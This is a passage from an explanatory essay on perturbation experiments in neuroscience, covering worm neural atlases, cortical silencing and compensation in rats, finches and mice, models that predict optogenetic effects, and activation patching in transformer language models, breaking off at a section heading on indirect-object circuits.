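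If a single power series described the response everywhere, the terms measured near one state would determine the response in every other state. But errors in measuring those terms would cause larger errors in the predicted response farther from that state. For example, a third-order term with a coefficient of 1 adds 1 to the response at an input of 1 but only 0.001 at an input of 0.1, where noise could easily hide it.

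An experimenter could try to avoid such assumptions by testing every combination of levels. For two units with ten levels each, this takes 100 tests and would reveal the threshold. For 20 such units, it takes 10^20 tests, which would last about 3 million years at a million tests per second. Even then, the response between neighbouring levels is unknown unless it is reasonably smooth.

### Pairs of small changes

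Lee and colleagues base their proposed design for the worm on a statistical model of its neural activity. They used recordings of immobilised worms and picked 50 neurons from the front of the body at a time. Calcium in a neuron rises as it becomes more active, so they classified each neuron's calcium as rising, falling or flat. Fifty neurons with three states each have about 7 × 10^23 joint states, but an eight-minute recording gives only 80 to 120 independent samples.

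They therefore fitted a *maximum entropy model*, which matches how often each neuron is in each state and how often each pair of neurons are in the same state, but is otherwise as random as possible. *Searching for collective behavior in a small brain* (2018) had fitted such models to groups of up to 50 of the worm's neurons and found that they also predicted many statistics not used in the fitting.

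Each perturbation involves two neurons, a "target" and a "matcher". With a small probability ε, the experimenter sets the matcher to the same state as the target. If ε = 0.01, this happens one time in a hundred, and the matcher otherwise behaves as usual. The effect is like a slightly stronger connection between the two neurons.

The readout is how the 50 neurons divide among the three states, for example with 30 in the largest group, 15 in the next and 5 in the smallest. There are 234 possible divisions, and the perturbation shifts their probabilities. Lee and colleagues measure the size of the shift with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which reflects how easily one could tell the perturbed system from the unperturbed one. For small perturbations it is approximately

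D = ½ Σ Fₐᵦ εₐ εᵦ

where a and b each stand for one choice of matcher and target, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of such choices. The numbers Fₐᵦ make up the *Fisher information matrix*.

The formula explains why pairs of perturbations are enough. Suppose perturbations a and b each produce a divergence of 1 on their own. Together they produce 4 if they shift the probabilities in the same way, 0 if their shifts cancel, and 2 if the shifts are unrelated. Applying both at once shows where the actual value falls in this range. Adding a third perturbation introduces no new term for all three together, so experiments on the three pairs already give the answer.

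Fifty neurons still allow 2,450 choices of matcher and target, and about 3 million ways to combine two of these choices. Lee and colleagues put the number of combinations at over a million and conclude that mapping all 50 neurons would be difficult. Ten neurons allow only 90 choices and 4,095 combinations. The team considers mapping ten neurons feasible, especially with methods that estimate a whole matrix from some of its entries.

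Experimenters could run fewer experiments if they measured the change in each division's probability instead of only the overall divergence. Small changes in probability add together, so applying the 2,450 perturbations one at a time would be enough to calculate the whole matrix. But this requires accurate estimates of 234 probabilities, which a recording with about 100 samples cannot provide, so experimenters would have to pool many recordings for each perturbation.

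#### How many samples a small change needs

Lee and colleagues estimate that detecting a perturbation takes at least about

T = 1 / (ε²F)

independent samples, where F measures how sensitive the system is to that perturbation. For the combination of changes with the largest effect, F is about 1,000, so ten samples are enough with ε = 0.01. With ε = 0.001, the same combination needs 1,000 samples, or well over an hour of recording at the rate of the original experiments. A combination with F = 10 needs 1,000 samples even at the larger ε. The design is therefore best at finding the few changes to which the worm is most sensitive, and it may take too long to show that other changes have little effect.

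In simulations with the fitted model, sensitivity was roughly inversely proportional to rank, so the tenth most influential combination had about a tenth of the effect of the first. The most influential combinations often centred on a few "pivotal" neurons, but these neurons differed between groups of 50 and even between repeated runs on the same data. Randomly reassigning the model's couplings to different pairs of neurons produced a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues conclude that the pattern depends on the overall distribution of couplings rather than on particular connections. They also note that their readout treats all neurons alike, and that specific neurons might be consistently important for a specific behaviour.

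This study simulated perturbations without perturbing any worms. The model's couplings come from correlations in recorded activity, and two neurons can be correlated because a third drives both. The simulations also assume that a model built from pairs of neurons still fits a perturbed worm, although copying one neuron's state to another could change how three or more neurons vary together. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that only a perturbation experiment can show whether the predictions are right.

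### An atlas of responses to single neurons

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) stimulated one neuron at a time while recording the rest of the worm's head. They used 113 worms and stimulated a neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes per worm, or at most about 9,000 stimulations in total. From these they measured 23,433 pairs, or 66% of the possible pairs among the 188 neurons in the head, counting the effect of A on B separately from that of B on A. Each of these pairs was measured between 1 and 59 times.

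Randi and colleagues chose stimulation lasting 0.3 or 0.5 seconds so that the neuron's calcium response would be about as large as its response to an odour. The perturbation was therefore within the normal range, but not as small as Lee and colleagues' mathematics requires.

A mild perturbation can keep a worm's nervous system close to its usual state, but preparing the worm for the experiment may already have changed that state. *TWISP* describes the genetically modified strain, whose neurons carry a light-sensitive protein for stimulation, an indicator that glows according to the calcium level, and coloured proteins that help researchers tell the neurons apart. When free to move, these worms travelled at an average of 0.02 millimetres per second after the drug treatment that switches on the light-sensitive protein, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. During the experiments they were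 immobilised but awake.

Randi and colleagues classified 1,310 of the pairs, about 6%, as functionally connected, meaning that the second neuron responded reliably when they stimulated the first. The 6% is a lower bound, because many pairs passed neither this test nor a separate one for reliably having no response. About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory. This is probably an underestimate too, because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active. Inhibition missed in a silent neuron might still matter a great deal when that neuron is active.

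#### Responses that the wiring did not predict

The worm's *connectome*, the map of the synapses between its neurons, has been available for decades. Randi and colleagues tested whether it predicts the responses by simulating the network. They took connection strengths from the connectome and estimated from gene expression which connections excite and which inhibit. The simulation included indirect paths, in which a signal reaches a neuron through other neurons.

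Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have larger measured responses, but across all pairs the predictions were poor. Their R², a measure of fit that equals 1 for perfect predictions, was below zero, meaning that predicting the average response for every pair would have done better. Choosing the strengths and signs to fit the measurements improved the predictions, but they were still poor when the simulation allowed only the connections in the wiring diagram.

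Part of the disagreement comes from signals that don't travel through synapses. Neurons can release molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to other neurons. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that largely lack one form of this release. The mutants' responses agreed somewhat better with the wiring diagram. Fifty-three pairs of neurons had a functional connection in ordinary worms and reliably none in the mutants, which makes them candidates for communication entirely outside the wiring.

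The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in worms without the mutation and weakly or not at all in the mutants. An experimenter who used the wiring diagram to choose which pairs to test might have skipped these.

The atlas also predicted which neurons are active together in unstimulated worms better than the wiring diagram did. This is a useful test because the stimulation experiments did not include that activity. But these worms were immobilised too, so the test conditions were similar to those in which Randi and colleagues built the atlas.

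#### Pairs and states the atlas leaves out

Randi and colleagues write that future experiments need to stimulate several neurons at once to reveal interactions among them. Suppose neuron C becomes active only when neurons A and B are active together, as with x₁ and x₂ in the threshold example. Stimulating either one alone produces no response in C, so the atlas could list C as unconnected to both.

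The atlas also reports average responses, but for most pairs the response varied across trials and animals, sometimes changing from excitation to inhibition. Randi and colleagues attribute this variation partly to the worm's state and recent history. If one neuron excites another in one state and inhibits it equally strongly in a second, equally common state, the average response is zero even though the connection is strong in both.

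*Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* accounts for the starting state in a model fitted to whole-brain recordings of worms. The study activated the neurons AVEL and AVER in the model at five moments of a recording and followed the activity of a third neuron, AVAR. The model predicts each neuron's activity from earlier activity, so the outcome depends on the moment chosen. To isolate the effect of the activation, the study subtracted a control run from each test. Repeating a stimulation from exactly the same state is much harder in a living worm, because experimenters can't return it to an earlier state.

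A model can therefore match the atlas and still be wrong about combinations of active neurons or other states of the circuit. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulated the neurons of a simulated worm circuit one by one and compared the results with the atlas. Without stimulation, the simulated neurons settled into a single steady state, with higher activity in the neurons for forward movement. A match would be evidence for the model's slopes around that state, but it would give little evidence about what happens when two of the neurons become active together.

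### A plan to measure every neuron

Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, propose to measure much more than slopes. The group includes Kording, who had studied the microprocessor with Jonas, and its plan resembles how engineers simulate a chip. Engineers can calculate what the whole chip does because they know how each transistor's output depends on its inputs. The group wants the same kind of rule, an *input-output function*, for each of the worm's neurons and muscle cells. A computer could then combine these functions with a simulated body and environment to predict the worm's behaviour.

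This approach could greatly reduce the number of experiments. If each neuron has ten inputs that are either on or off, its rule has 1,024 rows. All 302 rules together have 309,248 rows, compared with 8 × 10^90 for the whole network. An experiment that records many neurons can also fill in a row for each of them.

The reduction in interventions depends on knowing which neurons are the inputs. The wiring diagram lists synaptic inputs, but the responses to RID show that it misses non-synaptic ones. If any of the other 301 neurons could be an input, the rule for a single neuron could have as many as 2^301 rows. Haspel and colleagues include non-synaptic signals in their definition of an input-output function, so experiments would have to find the inputs as well as measure their effects.

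They consider recordings without perturbations insufficient for this because many different sets of neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour, so the behaviour doesn't show which set is right. Kulkarni and Bassett (2024), in *Towards principles of brain network organization and function*, make a similar point about detailed models of neurons, which can have more than a hundred parameters even for the worm. According to Haspel and colleagues, a lack of suitable data also held back OpenWorm, an earlier project to simulate the whole animal. They say that existing maps of responses to stimulation give only average linear interactions, and that researchers need to stimulate or silence neurons in combination.

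#### The number of worms

Haspel and colleagues estimate that one experimental setup running continuously could process about 50,000 worms a year. They regard this as clearly enough to measure all pairwise stimulations. They count about 90,000 of these, including each pair twice, once in each order. If the experimenter stimulates both neurons at the same moment, order doesn't matter and there are 45,451 pairs.

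One proposal is to breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being light-sensitive, so that a flash over the whole worm activates a random set of neurons and there is no need to aim light at individual ones. The proposal's estimate is that about 80% of worms would have one, two or three light-sensitive neurons, but for 302 neurons the correct figure is 72%. About 13% would have none and could serve as controls.

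This method is simple, but it would not cover all pairs evenly. About 27% of the worms, or roughly 13,600 of the 50,000, would have exactly two light-sensitive neurons. Because the pairs are random, some would repeat, and only about a quarter of all pairs would occur on their own in at least one worm. Counting worms in which other neurons are active too, about 89% of pairs would occur at least once, and a typical pair would occur in about two worms. That is very few, given how much responses varied from worm to worm in the atlas. More setups would help, and so would a model that predicts the results for some combinations from the results for others.

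Haspel and colleagues also write that within a year it would be possible to densely sample the inputs to all the neurons. With enough setups, this is true for pairs of inputs, but it doesn't follow for larger combinations. A neuron with 20 inputs has more than a million on-or-off combinations, and only 190 of them have exactly two inputs on. Measuring pairs is enough if interactions among three or more inputs are negligible, but we can't establish that they are by measuring pairs alone.

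#### How much recording

Haspel and colleagues estimate a surprisingly low total recording time of about 900,000 seconds, or 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. That is 250 hours, or a little over ten days, although they give it as 250 days. They acknowledge considerable uncertainty because nobody knows how complicated the worm's neurons are.

The estimate depends on the form assumed for the input-output functions. The calculation uses models in which the output is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the inputs, so the experimenter has to estimate one weight for each function included. A model with 20 inputs and no interactions needs 20 weights for its slopes. Adding every pair of inputs requires 190 more, and including every combination brings the total to over a million.

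They also tested the idea on a simulated network of 100 neurons. Longer recordings improved the predictions somewhat, and artificial perturbations during the recording improved them far more. This is good evidence that perturbations provide information that recordings alone lack. But the simulated network was linear, so stimulating two neurons together always had the sum of their separate effects. The test therefore could not show how many perturbations it takes to find interactions, which are the reason for stimulating neurons in combination.

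The proposal recommends stimulating neurons with light that is as brief and dim as possible, so that the activity doesn't spread through chains of other neurons and make indirect effects look direct. It also suggests slightly suppressing all the neurons and muscles for the same reason. Both measures make it easier to see which neuron affects which, but they keep the system away from strong activity, where a threshold might matter. Measuring the full input-output function would also require stronger stimulation and experiments in several natural states.

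Under the proposal, a successful model has to produce the worm's basic behaviours and their variation between individuals, and react as real worms do to any kind of stimulation. It leaves out slower processes such as learning, because the experiments would last only minutes. Haspel and colleagues think the same measurements would be infeasible for neurons in the human cortex, which have around 10,000 inputs each. They hope researchers can learn from the worm how to predict neurons' input-output functions from wiring and molecules, and so avoid measuring every one in larger brains.

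#### Progress since the proposal

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* still described systematic measurement of neurons' input-output functions across the whole worm as something that current methods "support proposals" for. Models based on the connectome could reproduce specific behaviours when connected to a simulated body, but data remained scarce, and recordings alone often left the models' parameters undetermined. The field also had no standard tests, and the report called for ones that include responses to controlled perturbations. Without such tests, a model could score well by predicting ordinary activity and still fail to predict the effects of an intervention.

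The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* also reports that researchers have stimulated and recorded neurons throughout the worm, but that the datasets are too small to model the whole animal. The activity, wiring and molecular data come from different worms. The essay suggests stimulating and recording a worm's neurons first, then mapping the molecules and wiring of the same animal. This would show whether a neuron responded unusually because its connections were unusual. Researchers would still have to stimulate as many combinations of neurons, unless they learned to predict the interactions from the maps.

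In the meantime, researchers still use the atlas's data. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026) bases its worm experiment on 23,180 neuron pairs from the atlas, with 168 stimulated neurons and 185 responding ones.

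## Silencing parts of the cortex and predicting the result

Neuroscientists who study the *cortex*, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, often use much larger perturbations than those in the worm atlas. They silence a whole area and check whether the animal can still do a task. This can reveal effects that mild perturbations are too weak to produce, and a large change in behaviour takes few trials to detect. But the result is harder to interpret, because the part of the brain that failed may not be the part they silenced.

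### Natural and unnatural patterns of activity

*Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) describes perturbations geometrically. The activity of all the neurons at one moment is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. During a task, the wiring and the inputs allow only some of the possible activity patterns, so the observed points cover a small part of the space, such as a curved surface. Jazayeri and Afraz call this part the *intrinsic manifold*. An *on-manifold* perturbation moves the neurons to another pattern that they produce naturally, while an *off-manifold* perturbation pushes them into a pattern that they never produce during the task.

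Both large and small perturbations can stay on the manifold or leave it. If two neurons always fire at matching rates, anywhere from 0 to 10 spikes per second, raising both from 2 to 8 is a large change that stays on the manifold. Lowering only one of them from 5 to 4 is a small change that moves activity off it. Silencing one while the other keeps firing always moves activity off the manifold.

If changing the activity of both neurons together changes the animal's behaviour, the experimenter has good evidence that their natural activity affects it. But the result would be the same whether the behaviour depended on the first neuron, the second or their average. To find out which, the experimenter has to change one neuron's activity without changing the other's, which takes their joint activity off the manifold.

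Off-manifold results can be misleading in a different way. Suppose the speed of a movement is

speed = x₁ + 3 × |x₁ − x₂|

where x₁ and x₂ are the two firing rates. In natural activity the rates are equal, so the second term is zero and the speed is simply x₁. If the experimenter silences the second neuron while the first fires at 5, the speed jumps from 5 to 20. The second neuron seems to hold the movement back, although in natural activity the animal moves faster whenever this neuron fires more. The measurement is correct, but it describes a state that the animal does not enter by itself.

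Jazayeri and Afraz recommend perturbations that respect the natural patterns of neural activity. They imagine a Martian who can move every atom in a clock separately. The Martian would learn how the clock works much sooner by turning whole cogwheels, which keeps each wheel's atoms in their usual positions relative to one another. Random perturbations of low-level parts can work in a small nervous system, and they cite a study that used them to match movements of fly larvae to sets of neurons. For more complex nervous systems and more flexible behaviours, they expect there to be too many combinations to test.

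No experiment can keep the whole brain on its manifold, though. If a third neuron normally fires at the same rate as the other two, raising those two from 2 to 8 makes their rates differ from the third's. Jazayeri and Afraz point out that any on-manifold perturbation of a subset of neurons has this problem. It is unavoidable because an intervention must set some neurons independently of the rest to show what they cause.

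### Behaviours that return without the silenced area

In *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) review the assumptions behind such experiments and warn that the results are hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network. An earlier experiment from Ölveczky's laboratory tested the assumption that a change in behaviour reflects the function of the silenced circuit (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015, *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*).

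Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, with 700 milliseconds between presses. A trial counted as successful if the interval was within 20% of this target (560 to 840 milliseconds). In five trained rats, they injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the motor cortex on the side that controls the preferred paw. The success rate dropped markedly, and the paw movements lost their usual form. Two of the rats also received larger injections and then made only a few single presses, earning no rewards.

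Yet rats could still perform the task after permanently losing this part of the motor cortex. They were first tested five to ten days after the operation, with no practice in between, so they had not relearned the skill. In one rat that went through both procedures, the lowest dose of muscimol disrupted lever presses, but ten days after the researchers destroyed the area, the rat performed as it had before. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the discovery began when Ölveczky accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection. He then decided to destroy the area to see whether the effect would be the same.

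Since the circuits behind the rats' skill are poorly understood, Otchy and colleagues looked for the cause in zebra finches. A brain area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which is thought to control the timing of the song. When they silenced Nif with muscimol in five birds, the song became as unstructured as young birds' first attempts. After they destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds started singing again two days later, and their song was close to normal.

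They then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, HVC's activity between songs fell sharply at once. It recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours, so about 63% of the lost activity had returned by then. By the second day, the birds were reliably singing their old song.

Otchy and colleagues simulated HVC as a synfire chain, and their model suggests how this could happen. A neuron in the chain might have a threshold of 10 and receive 8 units of excitation from the previous group and 3 from Nif. Without Nif, it stays silent and the chain breaks. Real neurons can become more excitable after being too quiet for a while. Once the neuron's threshold drops below 8, it fires again and the chain works without Nif. In this model, HVC needs excitation from Nif at first, but doesn't need Nif to supply any information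 about the song.

A permanent lesion also cannot show by itself whether an area is directly involved in a behaviour. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity* notes that the behaviour may return because the lost area was never directly involved or because another area took over.

The same paper adds that a lesion can make other regions malfunction or degenerate. Technology Networks' *The Brain Bounces Back* describes mice that detect a pole with their whiskers. Silencing the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, stopped them from detecting the pole, but they recovered the ability after losing the area permanently. Mice without a barrel cortex could also learn the task. This shows that other parts of the brain can perform the task, but it doesn't show which parts an intact mouse uses.

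Brain areas can be redundant in the same way as units B and C in the three-unit circuit. *Methods matter*, a guide to temporary and permanent lesions, gives the example of rapid eye movements in monkeys and other primates. The frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain both connect to the circuit that moves the eyes. Permanently removing either area impairs these movements only for a while, but removing both impairs them for good.

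Redundancy can also hide the effects of temporary silencing. In *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action*, silencing one of two motor areas in mice impaired performance less than silencing both, even when the experimenters used less laser power for the pair. Brief silencing can therefore lead researchers to underestimate an area's role as well as overestimate it.

### Compensation while an area is still silent

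Some compensation takes only minutes. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced a part of the monkey parietal cortex that neuroscientists associate with decisions about what an animal sees. The monkeys' choices became biased, but the bias faded over about 30 minutes while the area was still silent, and it was smaller in later sessions. Averaging over a long session could hide this kind of bias. If a bias of 20 percentage points fell steadily to zero in 30 minutes, the average over two hours would be only 2.5 points.

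Networks can also compensate immediately, without changing any connections. *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* (Barrett, Denève and Machens, 2016) shows this in models that keep excitation and inhibition closely balanced. For example, ten neurons might represent a signal by their total activity while inhibiting one another. If two die, the other eight receive less inhibition and fire more, which restores the total. This works until the surviving neurons can no longer balance excitation and inhibition.

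Compensation for a disrupted region may depend on its connection to one particular region. The BRAIN Initiative, a US research programme, describes an experiment on two connected regions that plan movements. When researchers cut the connection between them and then disrupted one, the disrupted region did not recover, even though the other still worked normally. To prevent compensation, an experimenter could therefore silence the connection as well as the region, but would then have another intervention to interpret.

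*Recurrent neural circuits overcome partial inactivation by compensation and re-learning* studies silencing in artificial networks with loops, trained to make decisions about sensory evidence. It compares networks that differ in complexity, robustness and ability to learn. In sufficiently complex networks, the pathways still active compensated for the silenced neurons. Networks that could still learn used feedback on their choices to adapt during the silencing. In both cases, a small change in behaviour was poor evidence that the silenced neurons had contributed little.

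The study therefore proposes a *Functional Integrity Index*, which measures how much a perturbation alters the network's computation and predicts how much it will disrupt behaviour. Researchers can calculate the index easily in an artificial network, where they can read every unit. In an animal, they would have to record the circuit while part of it is silenced. Withholding feedback on silenced trials would make relearning less likely, but it would not prevent immediate compensation.

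These findings complicate the common claim that some group of neurons is "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour. Neuroscientists usually call neurons sufficient if activating them triggers the behaviour in an otherwise intact brain. Ramaswamy's definition is much stricter, because the circuit has to work with all other neurons silent. In *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*, an essay in The Transmitter, Grace Lindsay argues that sufficiency always depends on the state of the rest of the system. Chemicals called neuromodulators can drastically change how a circuit responds, so the same stimulation may trigger a behaviour in one experiment and fail to in another. Lindsay suggests instead using perturbations to build models of the whole process.

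### A model that fits better and predicts worse

A model can reproduce recorded activity perfectly and still have the wrong causes. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, illustrate this with two brain areas, A and B, that are always either both active or both quiet. In one possible circuit, an outside input activates A on half of all trials, and A always activates B. In the other, each area has its own input, and whichever area becomes active always activates the other. If each input arrives independently with probability p, at least one arrives with probability

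2p − p²

This is one half when p is about 0.29. Both circuits then produce joint activity on half of the trials, so recording whether the areas are active can't tell them apart, however many trials are recorded. Silencing B can, because A is still active on 50% of trials in the first circuit but on only 29% in the second, where B no longer helps activate it.

#### A test on simulated circuits

Sourmpis and colleagues built two larger circuits of this kind, each with 500 simulated neurons. One had connections only from A to B, and the other had connections in both directions, but their ordinary activity was almost identical. The team fitted models to 1,000 trials from each circuit and kept another 1,000 for testing. None of the models received information about which way the connections ran.

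The standard model was a type of artificial network that researchers often fit to brain recordings. Its neurons have graded activity, and any neuron can excite or inhibit any other. The biological model had four additional features:

- Its neurons produce spikes.
- Each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, a rule known as *Dale's law*.
- Inhibitory neurons connect only to neurons in their own area.
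- The fitting procedure favours sparse connections between areas.

Each model had to predict how activity in A would change when the experimenters activated or silenced B. These were *held-out perturbations*, because the models were fitted only to ordinary trials. The table gives the distance between each model's activity in A and the real circuit's activity, so lower numbers are better. The first number in each cell is for the one-way circuit and the second is for the two-way circuit.

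| Model | Ordinary trials | Perturbed trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.16 / 0.17 | 1.15 / 1.22 |
| Biological | 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.25 / 0.28 |
| Biological, without Dale's law | 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.86 / 2.21 |
| Biological, with inhibition between areas | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.54 / 1.19 |
| Biological, without spikes | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.19 / 0.46 |
| Biological, without the preference for sparse connections | 0.20 / 0.19 | 1.37 / 0.19 |

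The standard model fitted ordinary trials slightly better than the biological model but did far worse on perturbed ones. It predicted that silencing B would make A active on every trial. When the experimenters silenced B in the real circuits, the proportion of trials with A active changed by 0 percentage points in one and about 3 in the other. Averaged over all the perturbations, the standard model's error in this proportion was 48.5 points, compared with 7 for the biological model.

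Dale's law and local inhibition accounted for most of the improvement. The experimenters silenced B by exciting its inhibitory neurons, a common optogenetic method. In a model without Dale's law, the neurons representing inhibitory cells may excite some of their targets, so the simulated light has the wrong effect from the start. If the model also lets inhibition reach other areas, the light suppresses A directly, which does not happen in the real circuit. Ordinary recordings contain too little information to rule out these wrong connections.

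Neither spikes nor the preference for sparse connections made a statistically significant difference on the perturbed trials. The value of 1.37 in the table has a margin of error of 1.42, so it is not good evidence of a large effect. Sourmpis and colleagues suggest that spikes may matter more for perturbations with precise timing, since theirs affected many neurons for a relatively long time.

#### A test on mice

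The mouse data came from an experiment that Esmaeili and colleagues published in 2021. On half of the trials, the experimenters moved one of the mouse's whiskers. After a one-second delay, a sound signaled that the mouse could lick a spout for water. On the other trials, the whisker did not move, and licking after the sound led to a time-out. They recorded 6,182 units, mostly single neurons or small clusters, from 12 areas in 18 mice.

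Sourmpis and colleagues modelled six of these areas, from the sensory cortex for the whiskers to the motor cortex for the tongue and jaw. They randomly chose 200 probably excitatory and 50 probably inhibitory recorded neurons from each area, and matched each of the model's 1,500 neurons to one recorded neuron. Because no single session included all the recorded neurons, they combined recordings from many sessions. The model also produced a jaw movement, which a separate program classified as a lick or no lick. This program was right 94% of the time on real jaw movements.

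In other sessions, Esmaeili and colleagues had silenced one area at a time while the whisker moved, during the delay, or when the mouse could lick. Sourmpis and colleagues silenced the same areas in the models, whose connections they had not fit to these sessions, and compared the change in how often the models licked with that in the mice. The sessions had no neural recordings during the silencing, so licking was the only readout.

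The standard model's predictions were off by 21 percentage points on average and the biological model's by 16, about a quarter less. Dale's law and local inhibition again helped most. Spikes helped slightly, and the preference for sparse connections did not help. On ordinary trials, the standard model again fitted better, with a distance of 0.62 compared with 0.76 for the biological model.

An average error of 16 points is still large. If silencing an area reduced licking by 20 points, a model with that error might predict a reduction of only 4. The biological model was accurate for the first sensory area and for two motor areas near the end of the pathway, but it tended to underestimate the effects of silencing the other three. The significance test compared networks with different random starting values, three to six per model, so it does not show how well the result would hold in other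 mice.

The perturbations were not completely held out, either. Sourmpis and colleagues set the strength of the simulated light in the models to the value that best reproduced how often the mice licked. Adjusting this one value cannot make a model match many areas and time windows, but it can lower the average error. If they chose the value for the biological model alone, it also gave that model an advantage over the standard one.

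Sourmpis and colleagues also used a fitted model to find the 20 neurons that would change the jaw movement most if briefly stimulated. This worked in simulations, but they have not tried it in mice.

### Predicting stimulation from a resting brain

Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, tried to predict the effects of stimulation without building a model of the circuit. They placed 96 electrodes in a 4-by-4-millimetre patch of the prefrontal cortex in two monkeys and recorded activity while the animals sat awake in the dark. Later they stimulated one electrode at a time for 120 milliseconds, using a current well below the level that makes a monkey move its eyes, and recorded how activity changed at the other electrodes.

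The prediction used *convergent cross-mapping*. If activity at electrode X influences activity at electrode Y, Y's recent history should contain traces of X's activity. The method therefore tries to reconstruct X's activity from Y's history. A successful reconstruction suggests that stimulating X will affect Y. To rule out chance, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues compared each result with artificial data with similar overall dynamics but no causal links.

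In both monkeys, activity changed more after the stimulation at electrodes with a stronger predicted link to the stimulated one. Distance explained part of this relationship, because nearby electrodes had stronger predicted links and also responded more, but it persisted after the researchers removed the effect of distance. Five alternative methods failed to give consistent results in both animals. These included Granger causality, which tests whether past activity at one electrode improves predictions of future activity at another.

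In a simulated network with known connections, the correlation between predicted links and measured effects was 0.50, compared with 0.32 for Granger causality. A correlation of 0.50 is useful for choosing which electrode to stimulate, but it accounts for only a quarter of the variation between responses. The effect is measured by comparing spike counts in the 200 milliseconds before and after stimulation without regard to direction, so a rise from five spikes to eight gives the same value as a fall from eight to five.

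The method also considers only two electrodes at a time. An experimenter could stimulate any of 4,560 pairs among the 96 electrodes, and Nejatbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not extend to the joint effects of stimulating two at once. They also tested it only at rest. The prefrontal cortex receives different inputs while a monkey does a task, so the links may change. In simulations, the method tolerated shared inputs unless they were stronger than the circuit's own signals, but this does not show that the links stay the same.

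### Choosing which perturbations to hold out

The standard model of the mouse cortex did better on new ordinary trials, and only the silencing experiments revealed its mistakes. Testing on ordinary trials alone would therefore have favoured the wrong model. A held-out perturbation tests more directly than a better fit to ordinary activity whether a model can predict a circuit's response to new conditions, but it is only informative about similar perturbations.

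Six areas and three time windows give 18 ways to silence one area in one window. A model that predicts the results of all 18 could still be wrong about the effect of silencing two areas together if they can replace each other, as the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can. Researchers could check this by fitting a model to ordinary activity and single silencings, then testing it on some held-out pairs of silencings.

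The mouse models also cannot recover over several days as the finches did, because the models' connections and thresholds are fixed after fitting. Even perfect predictions for a one-second silencing would not show what happens after a permanent lesion. Predicting that would require a model with rules for how neurons adjust, and testing the prediction would require held-out data from the days after the lesion.

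Researchers also have to test the model on data they didn't use to fit it. They could set the strength of the simulated light using three of the six areas and test the model on the other three. Sourmpis and colleagues propose using perturbation tests repeatedly to find what a model lacks and improve it. But once researchers have changed a model because it underestimated the effect of silencing some area, they have used that result to build the model and need a new perturbation to test the revised version.

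## Circuits found in language models

Researchers can start every run of a language model from the same state, so they avoid two problems that arose in the animal studies. After the finches lost a brain area, the rest of their song system changed within hours, and Sourmpis and colleagues had to build their mouse model from many recording sessions. Each experiment on a language model takes only the computing time of another run.

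Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which move information from one token's position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately. Every head and perceptron adds its output to a running total that later layers use as input. The model uses the final total to calculate a score, called a *logit*, for each possible next token. A higher logit makes the token more probable.

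### Copying an activation between two prompts

The standard experiment is *activation patching*. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some of a model's internal values, or *activations*, with values stored from a run on a different input. Other names for it include causal tracing and interchange intervention. An example from *PatchLens* (2026) takes three runs:

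1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations. It answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". It answers "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one position with the stored one. Measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

The usual readout is the difference between two logits. Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is +4 on the first prompt and −4 on the second. If the patch raises the second prompt's difference to +2, it has produced 6 of the 8 points that separate the prompts, or 75% of the effect.

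The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the patch changes little besides information about the landmark. Anything the two runs share, such as a signal that a place name comes next, stays the same. This avoids the mistake Yavuz found with the capital-city neurons.

A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret. According to *PatchLens*, it means that the relevant information is elsewhere. But the answer may also depend on two activations together, so that patching only one has no effect while the other keeps its Colosseum value.

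### Why cheap runs are not enough

GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At 1,000 runs per second, patching each of the 144 heads alone takes a fraction of a second, all 10,296 pairs take ten seconds, and all 487,344 triples take about eight minutes. Testing all 2^144 combinations would take about 7 × 10^32 years. These times are for only one pair of prompts, with each head patched as one unit. Patching each head separately at each position of a 14-token prompt gives 2,016 units and about two million pairs.

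*Attribution patching* estimates the effect of patching each unit from a few runs of the model, rather than one run per unit. It calculates how steeply the readout changes with each activation, then multiplies this slope by the difference between the two prompts' activations. Like the mild perturbations in the worm, it can miss a threshold that lies beyond the starting activation.

Neither method tests combinations of units. Randomly sampled ablations of many units at once can test them if few interactions matter. However, the hardness proofs for multi-layer perceptrons rule out a fast search that works on every network, unless P = NP.

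### The circuit for indirect objects

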